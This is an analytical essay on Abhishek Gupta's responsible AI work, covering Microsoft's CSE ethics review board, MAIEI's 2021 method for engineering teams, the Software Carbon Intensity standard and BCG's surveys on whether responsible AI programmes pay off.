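# Abhishek Gupta's responsible AI work at Microsoft and Boston Consulting Group

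## Gupta's career and the ethics review board at Microsoft

Abhishek Gupta (20 December 1992 – 30 September 2024) was a machine learning engineer who worked on responsible AI at Microsoft and then at Boston Consulting Group (BCG). He was born in India and earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from McGill University in Montreal in 2015. He worked as a software engineer at the telecommunications company Ericsson and later joined Microsoft. While working in industry, he also led the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), a non-profit he co-founded in May 2018. It grew out of public meetups he had begun hosting in 2017, where people did assigned reading, discussed it in small groups and then compared notes. He was BCG's Director for Responsible AI when he died at 31, according to MAIEI's *In Memoriam* (2024).

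The dates of Gupta's two corporate jobs are less exact. He was working at Microsoft and serving on an ethics review board there by March 2019, according to Akif's *Exploring the ethical implications of AI* (2019), a profile in McGill's alumni magazine. Two months later Gupta wrote that he had joined "recently", so he probably started in late 2018 or early 2019. He still held the job on 25 May 2021, according to CCA's *Abhishek Gupta* (2021), a short biography published on that date by the Council of Canadian Academies, where he served on an expert panel. He presumably moved to BCG after that. On his undated GitHub profile (atg-abhishek), he listed himself as a director for responsible AI at BCG Gamma, the firm's data science unit.

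### Principles first, procedures later

Responsible AI is the practice of building and using AI systems so that they meet stated standards of fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and accountability. Someone has to write these standards down before anyone can check a system against them. Microsoft did so early, adopting six principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. It later described accountability as the bedrock for the other five.

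Microsoft was slower to introduce ethics checks on its AI products, even though it had a large research arm working on these questions. It had set up a company-wide body, the Aether Committee, in 2016, but the committee's role was to advise senior leaders and guide teams. In April 2019, the company was still preparing to add an AI ethics review to its pre-release audits for privacy, security and accessibility, according to Dice's *Microsoft Hints at Ethics Review for A.I. Development* (2019). The first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns its AI principles into requirements, also dates from 2019, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

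Part of the reason for the lag is that a principle such as "fairness" does not specify which groups of users an engineer should compare, how big a gap in error rates is too big, or who may stop the project. According to ETCentric's *Microsoft Research Leads Team to Author AI Ethics Checklist*, researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University designed an AI fairness checklist with its intended users and, at practitioners' request, arranged it by six stages of design and deployment instead of by principle. Gupta had the same complaint about the field at large. He told Akif that he founded MAIEI after seeing that interest in AI ethics was "mostly talk and very little action".

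### How the board worked

At Microsoft, Gupta worked in Commercial Software Engineering (CSE), a group that built software jointly with large customers. *Reflections from Microsoft's Ignite The Tour* (Gupta, 2019) is the main description of the group's ethics board. Gupta published the article in May 2019, after speaking at a Microsoft training conference in Toronto.

A team that planned to use AI in any capacity submitted its project through an established pipeline. A committee of experts then reviewed the project against Microsoft's principles before any work began, including the system's design. The board's role was advisory. An undated biography, IVADO's *Abhishek Gupta*, calls it the CSE AI Ethics Review Board; by May 2021 its name was the CSE Responsible AI Board. It is unclear whether the board gained new powers with the new name.

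CSE's check came before a project started, while the audit Microsoft was planning for its products would come before release. The early check suited CSE because it built systems for particular customers, who would often deploy them, so there may never have been a Microsoft "release" to audit. Checking before the start also meant Microsoft could still decline the work without breaking a promise.

Neither Gupta's account nor the biographies give the number of projects the board reviewed, changed or turned away, so an outsider can't tell how much difference it made. Gupta wrote that clear guidelines and agreement with the company's mission made the process run smoothly, but it would also run smoothly if the board seldom asked for anything difficult, just as it would if teams gladly took its advice.

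CSE also had a more modest tool, a public repository called *Microsoft CSE's Machine Learning Best Practices*. Writing as atg-abhishek, Gupta set out to collect ways of handling real machine learning tasks before, during and after a project, for beginners and professionals. The front page lists three sample questions: how to deploy a model, which neural network architecture to try first, and how to make a model comply with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. Readers are invited to correct anything missing, outdated or wrong, and an open-source licence lets others reuse the material. The repository is small, with sixteen recorded changes and no packaged release. Of the sample questions, only the one about the GDPR concerns responsible AI, but it is listed with the question about architecture, so an engineer would come across it in the ordinary course of work.

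### Three arguments from 2019

The board's timing followed from Gupta's view that ethics has to be considered at the design stage. He said it should not be "a tab that you tick off at the end of your project". His example was Microsoft's guidelines for conversational AI, under which developers should think about how people will use a bot and take steps against abuse. The argument is sound, because by the end of a project the team has chosen its data and the customer has seen a demonstration, so an objection to the system's purpose is hardest to act on then. But the board's review took place before a project started and covered only the beginning, whereas Gupta wanted ethics present from the beginning "all the way to the end".

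Gupta expected responsibility for ethics to spread across everyone involved, with a smaller number of experts in support. He compared it to cybersecurity, which used to be a separate role that came in at the end of development. Companies gradually moved security earlier, until every engineer had to think about it, and they kept specialists for the hard problems.

The analogy has held up well on the organisational side. Microsoft now runs many AI problems through its security processes, with threat modelling, a severity scale for AI flaws and a response centre that takes outside reports. The analogy is weaker on substance, because engineers can usually settle whether an attacker can read a file but may well disagree about whether a lending model treats two groups fairly, even with the same numbers. Microsoft's breakdown of AI cases for 2025 may reflect this difficulty. It classed 28.0% as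 "not a vulnerability" and 7.4% as "not a safety harm", so in over a third of cases the reporter and the company had different ideas of what counts. Microsoft attributes the larger figure to continuing learning about what its scale covers. Gupta described a version of this problem in 2019, when he warned that people with technical backgrounds assume everyone already understands ethics. He recommended that they start with Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* and then work through case studies, which is sensible but gives an engineer much less guidance than a security test does.

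The third argument was that responsible AI is good for business. Gupta gave the example of a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face but works well only for certain types of faces. People whose faces it doesn't recognise reliably will find it miserable to use and may buy from a competitor whose system has fewer biases.

It does in this case, because the person whom the system fails is also the person who bought the phone. The argument loses most of its force when they are different people. Elsewhere in the same article, Gupta worries about automated decisions in finance and immigration, where historical bias can do serious damage. Immigration applicants can't respond by switching to a competitor. CSE's position was closer to this than to the phone example, because its customers were organisations and the people affected by a system were often those organisations' clients, patients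 or employees. Gupta's medical example works better for such a business. Doctors and medical associations will want to trace how a system reached a diagnosis before they approve it, so the demand for transparency comes from people who can refuse the product.

### What a review before the start can catch

Reviewers who see only a proposal can still catch many problems. They can ask whether anyone should build the system, whose data it needs, which people it will affect and whether a human will look at the decisions. If a team plans to score loan applicants from past lending records with nobody checking the output, reviewers can see problems in the proposal itself. Early review is also the only kind that can stop a team before it builds the wrong system.

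An ethics review board cannot measure a system that doesn't exist yet. With the face-unlock phone, a board could have asked whether the training images covered a wide range of faces, but it could not have known the error rates. While testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator it launched in 2025, Microsoft found that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children, whom the user had not asked for. A problem this specific would be hard to predict from a project proposal. Microsoft tightened the filter and accepted that it would also block some harmless images.

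Other faults appear only in use. Outside researchers found that an attacker could access files through Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, without the standard audit log recording it. Microsoft searched over 90 million security records, found no evidence of harm to customers, and repaired the logging. A customer may also use a system for a purpose that nobody reviewed, or the population it serves may change. Gupta says that people worked with the board to address concerns throughout their projects, but he describes no formal check after the first review and nothing for the period after delivery.

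If a team disagrees with an advisory board, the board can explain its reasons, put them in writing and take the matter to a manager who has authority. If the manager sides with the team, the board can do nothing more. Gupta attributes the process's success to clear rules and a shared mission, but that explains only the easy cases. He doesn't say what happened in any hard cases, such as one with a valuable customer, a deadline and a risk to people who had no part in the decision. An advisory role has one advantage over a veto, because teams are probably more candid with colleagues who can't cancel their project, but it leaves the outcome dependent on how much the people in charge care.

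### Microsoft's practice in 2026

Microsoft's present system keeps expert review but changes nearly everything else about the process. CSE's board looked at every project that used AI, which would be very difficult at the company's current volume. Between July 2025 and June 2026, employees submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features for review before release, or about ten each working day. Staff therefore answer a short set of factual questions, and software directs them to the requirements that fit the level of risk.

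Microsoft gives closer attention to a smaller group of cases it calls Sensitive Uses, where foreseeable use or misuse of a system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The team in charge has handled more than 1,900 of these cases since 2019, including over 450 in the latest year. Nearly 30% of that year's cases were custom systems for particular customers, the kind of work CSE did, and about a fifth of those were in healthcare and life sciences. Joint projects with customers evidently still raise difficult questions.

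The reviewers also have more authority behind them now. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead a Responsible AI Council that holds quarterly oversight meetings. "Champions" inside the product groups help with daily implementation, which is fairly close to Gupta's picture of shared responsibility with specialists in support. Some rules are now flat prohibitions. For instance, when Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, uses in a restricted category cannot go ahead. Yet the new report adds little on the question that Gupta's account leaves open. Microsoft says how many Sensitive Uses it reviewed and in which industries, but not how many it refused or sent back for changes.

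The largest difference is in timing. Microsoft still wants expertise early in development, but its formal reviews come before release, and monitoring and incident response continue afterwards. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that accompanied the report, ties the change to AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. An agent's risks depend on which tools it can reach, what it remembers and what permissions people give it, all of which can change after launch. The post therefore argues that organisations need to watch such systems and step in, "not just assess them before deployment". Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends email and manages calendars, went through a Sensitive Use review before its release to a limited group of customers in March 2026 and its general release in June. It must get the user's explicit approval before sending or changing anything, unless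 the original instruction already gave that approval. A review before the project started might have suggested this rule, but only testing and use could show whether it worked.

In September 2026 Microsoft's AI division put a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct out for public consultation in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, as Revell reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The Code covers how a model should behave in use, whereas CSE's board judged what a team proposed to build. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Such rules can cover situations that project reviewers could not foresee, but only if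 training instils the behaviour, and Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. The Code also applies only to Microsoft's in-house models, as Gibson noted in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). If a customer's system runs on another company's model, the safeguards on Microsoft's side are still the project review and whatever monitoring follows it.

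## A method for engineering teams, 2021

Microsoft's ethics board could judge a proposal, but engineers had to turn its advice into working software. *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), a report by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute (MAIEI), sets out Gupta's method for doing this. The report was written for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, so its recommendations are about government agencies. Gupta signed it as founder of MAIEI and as a Microsoft engineer and ethics board member, but it is not Microsoft policy.

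The commission had published a set of recommended practices in July 2020. MAIEI held a public workshop on them that September and submitted its comments on 13 January 2021. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), a later version of the practices, says that there is often a gap between stating high-level goals and carrying them out.

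MAIEI wanted responsible AI to add as little friction as possible to the way engineers already work. It also wanted people across the organisation to see the value of responsible AI and have the power to act on it, and someone to translate abstract standards into steps an engineer can carry out. Several of its detailed comments follow from these aims: agencies should name the people in charge, give responsible AI a mandatory budget line, and ask whether a project needs AI at all. MAIEI had not tried any of the four parts of its main proposal in an agency, so the report presents a design with no results yet.

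### Learning from other teams' projects

The Learning, Knowledge and Information Exchange (LKIE) is an internal system for sharing which responsible AI techniques worked on past projects and which failed. If one agency spends months reducing bias in software that processes text and there is no shared record, a team in another agency with the same problem starts from nothing and may pick a method that the first agency already knows doesn't work.

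Under the plan, each team fills in a standard template as it works, recording what it tried and how well it went. Tags on the template identify the industry and the branch of machine learning. A new team subscribes to the tags that match its project and receives updates from other teams. Practitioners discuss each completed template in a forum, and volunteers list themselves as contacts. When nobody on the staff has lived with the effects of a technology, the organisation consults outsiders who have and adds their experience to the record.

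Engineers have little time for extra forms, so Gupta wanted the templates built into the project management software that teams already used. He also wanted managers to consider this work in staff evaluations, informally at first and officially later. But the exchange's most useful entries are failures, and people are less likely to write one up if it may count against them. Gupta knew that people avoid admitting failure. He told the podcast Data Science Mixer in 2021 that he had helped organise a research workshop for negative results, and that people should take some pride in failures, which show that somebody tried. An agency would probably have to reward people for reporting, whatever the result.

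To judge whether the exchange works, Gupta borrowed a measure from site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. The measure, mean time to recovery (MTTR), is the average time a service takes to recover from a failure. Gupta adapted it to measure how quickly an organisation detects and deals with an ethical fault. In his example, someone points out bias in an internal language model, and the measure is how soon the team can replace the model, update the customers who rely on it and send them new guidance.

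The measure fits outages better than ethical faults. Users notice an outage within minutes, whereas a hiring model can reject qualified people for a year before anyone compares the results. If the clock starts when someone reports the bias, as in Gupta's example, that year doesn't count, and an organisation that never looks for bias gets an excellent score. Starting the clock when the fault began would be fairer, but investigators would have to work out when that was. It is also harder to say when an ethical fault is over than when an outage is, because people can disagree about when a model has become fair enough. Fixing the model also does nothing for the applicants it has already rejected.

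### The Three Ways

The second part adapts the "Three Ways" of DevOps, in which the people who write software and the people who run it share responsibility for it. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's version, colleagues hold each other accountable for the system as a whole, give fast, visible and accurate feedback, and keep learning and applying what they learn.

As stated, these rules are hardly more specific than the principles they were supposed to replace, but the routines that go with them are more detailed. Staff would write a shared manifesto on a page that anyone could comment on, with templates prompting them for the details that useful feedback needs. Practitioners, especially managers, would give regular talks on how the rules were working, and attendance would earn "unofficial continuing education credits". The team would hold a pre-mortem before a project to imagine the worst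 outcomes and plan against them, and a post-mortem afterwards to review what the rules had achieved.

Mutual accountability is the weakest of the three rules, because colleagues can point out a problem but may have no power to make anyone fix it. Gupta said on the podcast later that year that if everybody is responsible, nobody is, unless there is some way to hold them to it. The report leaves enforcement mostly to managers and staff evaluations.

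Gupta proposed measuring progress by adding questions on responsible AI to existing engineering surveys and by using software to check whether staff were discussing the Three Ways on internal forums. He added a caution about employees' privacy. The forum analysis would mainly measure discussion, and Gupta himself complained on the podcast that the field spent too much effort debating principles and too little trying them out.

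### Ranking the risks

The risk-prioritization matrix is meant to help teams decide which harms to address first, since they may identify dozens and have a deadline to meet. It is a grid, borrowed from cybersecurity, with the likelihood of a violation on one axis and its severity on the other. Gupta wanted teams to fill it in using evidence from the LKIE and a shared catalogue of known problems, similar to the public databases of software vulnerabilities. He chose a simple grid so that people in many different jobs could use it.

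He didn't specify a scale or a way of combining the two axes. A common convention is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores. The table applies this convention, with invented numbers, to an imaginary model that screens job applicants.

| Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rejections | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Missing explanations | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Leak of applicants' data | 5 | 1 | 5 |

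The team would work on biased rejections first, then on explanations for rejected applicants, and last on the data leak. Starting with biased rejections looks sensible, but the order of the other two is more doubtful, since the team puts the leak, the most severe harm on the list, behind one it rates as minor.

The scores cause the problem, because a 5 is only a quarter more than a 4 but the harm it represents may be many times greater. Suppose a leak has a 2% chance of happening in a year and would cost $20 million, including the harm to applicants. Its expected cost is 0.02 × $20 million, or $400,000. If biased rejections have a 20% chance and would cost $1 million, their expected cost is $200,000. If missing explanations have a 50% chance and would cost $50,000, theirs is $25,000. The leak now ranks first instead of last, although nobody has changed their mind about which harms are likely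 or severe.

Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, described the general problem in the 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. He showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Matrices perform worst when the more severe hazards are also the less likely ones, and can then do worse than choosing at random. The hiring example has this pattern, as do many real systems, in which small faults are common and disasters are rare.

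This weakness is particularly awkward for Gupta's method because he argues elsewhere in the same report that AI smooths out small errors while making "larger, more catastrophic errors much more likely". He gives this as a reason to pay people who find faults in AI systems. If he is right, agencies should worry most about the part of the grid that multiplication ranks lower.

A defender of the matrix could reply that without it, teams would often have no ranking at all and would work on the most recent complaint. A rough grid can separate a serious, likely harm from a trivial, unlikely one. Better data, which the LKIE was supposed to supply, would also help with common harms. It would help much less with a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because the LKIE would have no entries about it.

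The best repair is probably a separate rule that any harm scored 5, the top of the severity scale, gets a safeguard, however unlikely it seems. Gupta's work contains most of what this rule needs. The report calls for clear ways to switch a system off and for backup modes that work without the AI. In an essay on resilience, reprinted in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (Montreal AI Ethics Institute, 2021), he told engineers to ask what the worst result of an input could be and to plan for failure, since "systems will fail", but he never connected this advice to the matrix.

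Another problem is that the matrix was meant to help managers find the highest risks "to the success of the product", as Gupta put it, and these may not be the highest risks to people. A biased hiring model may succeed as a product for years because the employer, not the rejected applicants, pays for it. Even a team that tries to score harm to people can miss a lot of it. In the same volume, Iga Kozlowska summarised research by Jacob Metcalf and colleagues on algorithmic impact assessments, in which developers write down a system's likely effects. A team might record that error rates differ by no more than 10% between groups, but that figure leaves out the experience of a person the system repeatedly gets wrong. The quality of an assessment also depends on which experts happen to take part. The LKIE's consultations with affected people could help if the team holds them before it finalises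 the scores.

### The remark on superintelligence

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute itself set aside one severe and supposedly unlikely risk. Some workshop participants worried that the commission hadn't said how agencies would deal with misleading claims about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The report recommended that agencies address and dispel such "unwarranted misrepresentations", including those about the threats superintelligence might pose, "given how distant and perhaps unlikely it is".

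That was a common view in early 2021, but it is much harder to defend in December 2026. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were already treating superintelligence as something to plan for in *Governance of superintelligence*, published in May 2023. They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. Superintelligence hasn't arrived, but an agency whose systems may stay in use for decades can no longer safely assume that it is "distant". Gupta's advice on shutdown and backup modes has held up better than his forecast.

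### How much to show an engineer

The last part of the method is about the burden the other three create. Gupta started from Tesler's law, a rule of thumb in software design that every application has some complexity nobody can remove, so the designer can only decide who deals with it. If an agency lets developers choose freely among all the available fairness and privacy tools, they have to compare methods they know little about. But an agency that chooses for them may impose a method that doesn't suit their project, which they understand better than anyone.

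Gupta's compromise was progressive disclosure, in which the template shows new requirements as the project advances. A team building the hiring model might first have to say who will be affected and where the data comes from. After training, the team would have to report error rates by group, and before release it would have to explain how a rejected applicant can appeal. Design researchers and developer feedback would help the agency adjust how much to show at each stage.

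This should make the work less daunting, but it can hide a requirement until it is hard to meet. A team that learns just before release that it must explain each rejection may already have chosen a model that can't produce explanations. The template therefore has to show early any requirement that could change the design, even if nobody needs to fill it in until later. Gupta didn't discuss this exception, although it follows from his view that ethics belongs at the design stage.

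### The same ideas for companies

Gupta spent much of 2021 rewriting these ideas for people in ordinary companies. In February he published an essay on small steps towards responsible AI. He summarised it in his newsletter, Actionable AI Ethics, saying that teams should begin with partial and imperfect solutions because the number of technical and organisational variables otherwise stops them from starting. The advice is practical, though a company can easily take the first small step and then treat the work as finished. Gupta partly addressed this problem on Data Science Mixer, where he recommended Deon, a free tool for making ethics checklists. He had adapted it to produce a separate list for each stage of a project, so that a team would record what it had tried, the results and how much accuracy it had given up.

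An essay from April, reprinted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Volume 5, dealt with such trade-offs. Gupta's main example was a platform that earns money from advertising. Endless scrolling keeps people there longer, and personal data makes the advertisements more effective, but users lose time and privacy. He told teams to list each trade-off openly, including indirect effects, check it against the project's goals, and then look for a design that avoids the conflict. LinkedIn, for example, had asked users to recommend jobs to their contacts, which improved its suggestions without collecting ever more data about each person. Where the conflict remains, the team should set a limit on acceptable behaviour, monitor the system and decide in advance what to do if it crosses that limit.

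A written list makes it harder for a team to ignore a conflict, but it doesn't settle whose interests come first when no redesign can resolve it. If more scrolling means more revenue, the people who set the limit on scrolling are usually the ones who need the revenue, and Gupta gave users no say in the decision.

Gupta wrote more directly about power in a July essay on building an AI ethics team, reprinted in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. He put support from leaders first, because different units have different incentives and only leaders can give them a common mandate, resources and protection while they experiment. He also wrote that staff need an easy way to report which tools don't work, and that managers should tell them what was changed, what wasn't and why, or they will stop giving feedback. Gupta wanted companies to give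 engineers small decisions at first and larger ones as they showed skill, and to tie responsible AI to the company's stated values and performance reviews.

Later research suggests he identified the right obstacle. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of AI ethics workers in technology companies, found that company policies often had little connection with what product teams did and leaders gave too little support. Ethics workers had to rely on personal influence, at some risk to their careers, and the risk could be greatest for people from marginalised groups. Product teams sometimes released products without the ethics team's input, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

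The study also shows how much Gupta's advice depends on leaders' cooperation. In his essay, he explained what an ethics team needs from leaders but not what it should do if they refuse. He offered business arguments and appeals to company values, which can persuade an undecided leader but are less useful with one who has heard them and still wants to ship the product. He also did not say that the team should have the power to delay a release, which would have made it less dependent on leaders' goodwill.

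### A measure that became a standard

One measure that Gupta worked on in this period did become a formal standard. Alongside his other jobs, he chaired the standards working group of the Green Software Foundation, a non-profit consortium of companies and other organisations. The group developed Software Carbon Intensity (SCI), a score for the greenhouse gas emissions of a piece of software. Its formula is:

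SCI = ((E × I) + M) / R

E is the electricity the software uses, in kilowatt-hours, and I is the carbon emitted to produce each one. M is the software's share of the emissions from making and disposing of its hardware. R is the functional unit, such as a user or a request. To calculate a score under the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) Specification*, a team first decides which components to include and then picks the unit that best describes how the application grows.

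Suppose a model uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day, the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the day's share of hardware emissions is 1,000 grams. The total is (10 × 400) + 1,000, or 5,000 grams. If the model answers 10,000 requests that day, its score is 0.5 grams per request.

The score is a rate, so it can improve while total emissions rise. If engineers halve the electricity used per request but requests triple, the model uses 15 kilowatt-hours a day. With the same hardware, its emissions are (15 × 400) + 1,000, or 7,000 grams. The score falls to about 0.23 grams per request, but total emissions rise by 40%. A company that cares about the climate has to track both figures. The rate has an advantage for engineers: a company can't lower it by buying carbon offsets. Engineers have to use less electricity or hardware, or run the software where and when the electricity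 is cleaner.

Version 1.0 became an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, in March 2024 (ISO, *Information technology — Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification*, 2024). The Green Software Foundation has since extended it to AI. The extension covers an AI system's whole lifecycle and has separate scores for the system's provider and consumer (Green Software Foundation, *SCI for AI Specification Ratified*). Gupta shares the credit with many others, and the AI version, led by Navveen Balani and Henry Richardson, came after his death.

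SCI meets the aims of the 2021 report better than the report's own measures do. An engineer can calculate it from quantities that a company can measure or estimate, and can see which changes would lower it. Carbon emissions are also easier to measure than bias, because a gram of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever program emitted it. People can therefore agree on the unit even when they disagree about how much to cut. There is no such unit for biased rejections, and a standards committee can't create one by choosing a formula.

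## Advising companies at BCG on responsible AI before scale

At BCG, Gupta advised the executives who decide how much time and money their engineers can spend on responsible AI (RAI). BCG gave his title as senior responsible AI leader and expert, and said he worked with its chief AI ethics officer, Steven Mills, to help clients build complete RAI programmes. In a 2023 interview for Tech Brew's *Coworking* series, he described his job as "taming machines and the humans building those machines".

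BCG says a complete programme has five parts. The client chooses principles that suit its business and its risks. It sets up governance, with named roles, a way to escalate disputes, and a council of leaders from across the company. Staff build controls, performance measures and reporting rules into ordinary product development. Engineers get code libraries, technical playbooks and testing tools, such as ARTKIT, BCG's open-source software for probing generative AI systems for faults. The fifth part is a culture in which employees know what can go wrong and feel able to speak up.

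Gupta's 2021 method for engineering teams had no equivalent of the council. BCG's description leaves open whether the council can delay a product.

BCG cites its work for a life insurer that was building its first generative AI application, a tool for querying the company database in plain language. BCG set up the governance rules, mapped the risks and compiled a register of each risk and its controls. For a large American financial firm, it devised a way to sort AI systems by risk and a framework for testing them for bias. BCG counts both projects as successes but gives no figures for errors, complaints or costs.

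### Responsible AI first

In November 2022 Gupta, Mills and Kay Firth-Butterfield, then head of AI at the World Economic Forum, published the Forum's article *Scaling AI*, on whether companies starting out with AI should put their scarce resources into more AI or into responsible AI first. They recommended responsible AI first, "to achieve sustained success and better returns on investment", in a passage that VentureBeat quoted. They also offered a way to identify measures that take little effort and have a large effect, according to Monitaur's summary of the article, also titled *Scaling AI* (2022). Plausible examples would be a list of every AI system in use and a named person who takes complaints.

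In 2019 Gupta had argued that responsible AI (RAI) was good for business. The 2022 article makes the more demanding claim that it should come first. *Responsible AI Is About More Than Avoiding Risk*, which Mills and Sean Singer wrote with Gupta, Franz Gravenhorst, François Candelon and Tom Porter, explains why. As a company gets better at AI, it runs more applications, and more complicated ones, so more can go wrong. Yet of the executives who called AI a top strategic priority, only 19% said their organisation had a fully implemented RAI programme. Companies that put scaling RAI ahead of scaling AI had nearly 30% fewer AI failures, and tended to discover failures sooner and suffer less from them.

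The 30% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many systems each company ran. A company with 70 systems and 7 failures has 30% fewer failures than one with 100 systems and 10 failures, but the same failure rate. Companies that put RAI first may have built less AI, in which case 30% would be too high an estimate of the benefit. It would be too low if companies without RAI don't notice some of their failures, which Mills and colleagues point out may happen.

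### When a programme pays for itself

The case for setting up a responsible AI programme before scaling also depends on how many systems a company plans to run, because much of the programme's cost is the same for five systems as for fifty. In a made-up example, a programme costs $1 million to set up and cuts the cost of controls from $60,000 to $10,000 per system. It saves $50,000 on each one, so it breaks even at 20 systems.

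| Systems | Cost without the programme | Cost with the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $300,000 | $1,050,000 |
| 20 | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| 40 | $2,400,000 | $1,400,000 |

A company with five systems and no plans for more can reasonably wait, provided that it still pays for controls on those five.

Including the cost of failures can change the break-even point. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a failure that would cost the company $1 million, and the programme prevents 30% of failures. The programme then saves another 0.1 × 0.3 × $1,000,000, or $30,000 per system, and the break-even point falls to 13 systems. If a failure would cost $20 million, as it might at a hospital, the programme pays for itself with two systems. The kind of system can therefore matter more than the number of systems. But this calculation includes only what the company pays, so harm to a rejected job applicant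 counts only if the applicant can sue or newspapers report it.

The advice to start with cheap measures helps smaller companies but weakens the case for the full programme. If spending $100,000 on the easiest measures cuts the cost of controls from $60,000 to $40,000 per system, that step breaks even at five systems. The rest of the programme would then cost $900,000 and save a further $30,000 per system, so it would break even at 30 systems instead of 20. A company with 25 systems would do best to take the cheap step and not buy the rest of the programme that BCG sells.

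It makes sense to start earlier than these sums suggest, because companies in the survey behind much of this work took three years on average to begin seeing business benefits from RAI, as Stackpole reported in *New report documents the business benefits of 'responsible AI'*. A company with five systems today that expects to have forty in three years has a good reason to begin now. It will have to judge for itself how much to spend, since no industry standard exists, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?*.

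### The 2022 survey and what followed

MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG ran that survey in spring 2022. They questioned 1,093 executives at organisations with annual revenue of at least $100 million, across 22 industries and 96 countries. Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2022) published the results in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, with Gupta among sixteen contributors. According to Sayed's (2022) summary, which has the same title, BCG sponsored the research.

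Of the executives surveyed, 84% said responsible AI should be a top management priority, but only 56% said it was one at their companies. Only 52% had a programme of any kind, and 79% of those said theirs was limited in scale and scope. Respondents blamed a shortage of expertise (54%), untrained staff (53%), lack of attention from senior leaders (43%) and lack of funding (43%).

The number of companies with a full programme is less clear. Stackpole reported that a quarter of respondents claimed a fully mature one. But if 79% of the 52% with programmes had limited ones, only about 11% of all respondents had a programme that wasn't limited. The researchers classed 16% as "RAI leaders".

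How much progress companies have made since then depends on which earlier figure is used as the baseline. In 2025 the two organisations surveyed 1,221 people in 70 countries, and BCG reported that the share of companies with fully mature programmes had risen from 16% to 25%. But BCG's *New MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group Research Highlights the Gap* (2022), the press release for the first survey, had already put the share with comprehensive programmes at 25%, and measured from that figure the share has not changed.

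More companies have started implementing RAI, with 85% doing so in some form in the 2025 survey. BCG found that many had focused on policies and basic training, and much less on testing. Companies treated ethics similarly before AI. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's 2025 review of the research, cites a study of the largest American firms of 1994. Most had ethics codes, which are easy to adopt, but they varied widely in how far they put them into practice.

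Other surveys also suggest that most programmes are incomplete. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* reported an average score of 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4. McKinsey's next survey, of roughly 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026, put the average at 2.3, according to Oriserve's *McKinsey's 2026 AI Trust Survey Discovery*. Only about 30% reached level 3 in strategy, in governance or in controls over AI agents. The World Economic Forum applied a much stricter standard and found that fewer than 1% of organisations had fully implemented RAI, as reported in Outsource Accelerator's *Fewer than 1% of firms have full responsible AI in place*. Surveyors evidently define "fully" differently, since estimates of full implementation range from under 1% to 25%.

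### Whether responsible AI causes the returns

In 2022, RAI leaders reported better results than other companies. Stackpole reports that 41% of leaders had seen measurable business benefits, compared with 14% of less committed companies. Mills and colleagues report that half of the leaders said RAI had led to better products and services, compared with 19% of the rest, and 43% said it had sped up innovation, compared with 17%.

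More recent figures are just as favourable. In a survey by EY (2025), 81% of respondents said their company had improved innovation, 79% said it had become more efficient and productive, and 54% said its revenue growth had increased. EY found that the companies furthest along with RAI benefited most. PwC (2025) reported that nearly 60% of executives said RAI boosts efficiency and return on investment.

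None of this shows that RAI caused the gains. A profitable, well-run company can afford an RAI programme and would probably have done well without one. The surveys also rely on executives to judge their own companies, and an executive who has spent heavily on RAI has an obvious reason to say it worked. The wording matters too. PwC's *Driving value through Responsible AI*, an interview about the same survey, reports that 58% of executives said RAI "can enhance" returns, which an executive can believe without having seen any returns.

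The age of the programmes is another reason for caution. In BCG's 2025 survey, nearly a third were less than a year old and another 40% were one to three years old. If benefits take three years on average to appear, most of these programmes were too young to have produced many. PwC surveyed different people, so its results don't contradict BCG's, but some of its respondents were probably reporting benefits they expected.

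BCG also had a commercial interest in the answer. It sponsored the 2022 survey, Mills helped write the report, and both Mills and Gupta advised clients on the kind of programme the report recommended. EY, PwC and McKinsey sell advice too. The claim about returns therefore needs evidence from someone with less to gain. A commercial interest doesn't make the firms' numbers false, though, and BCG did publish unflattering ones about adoption.

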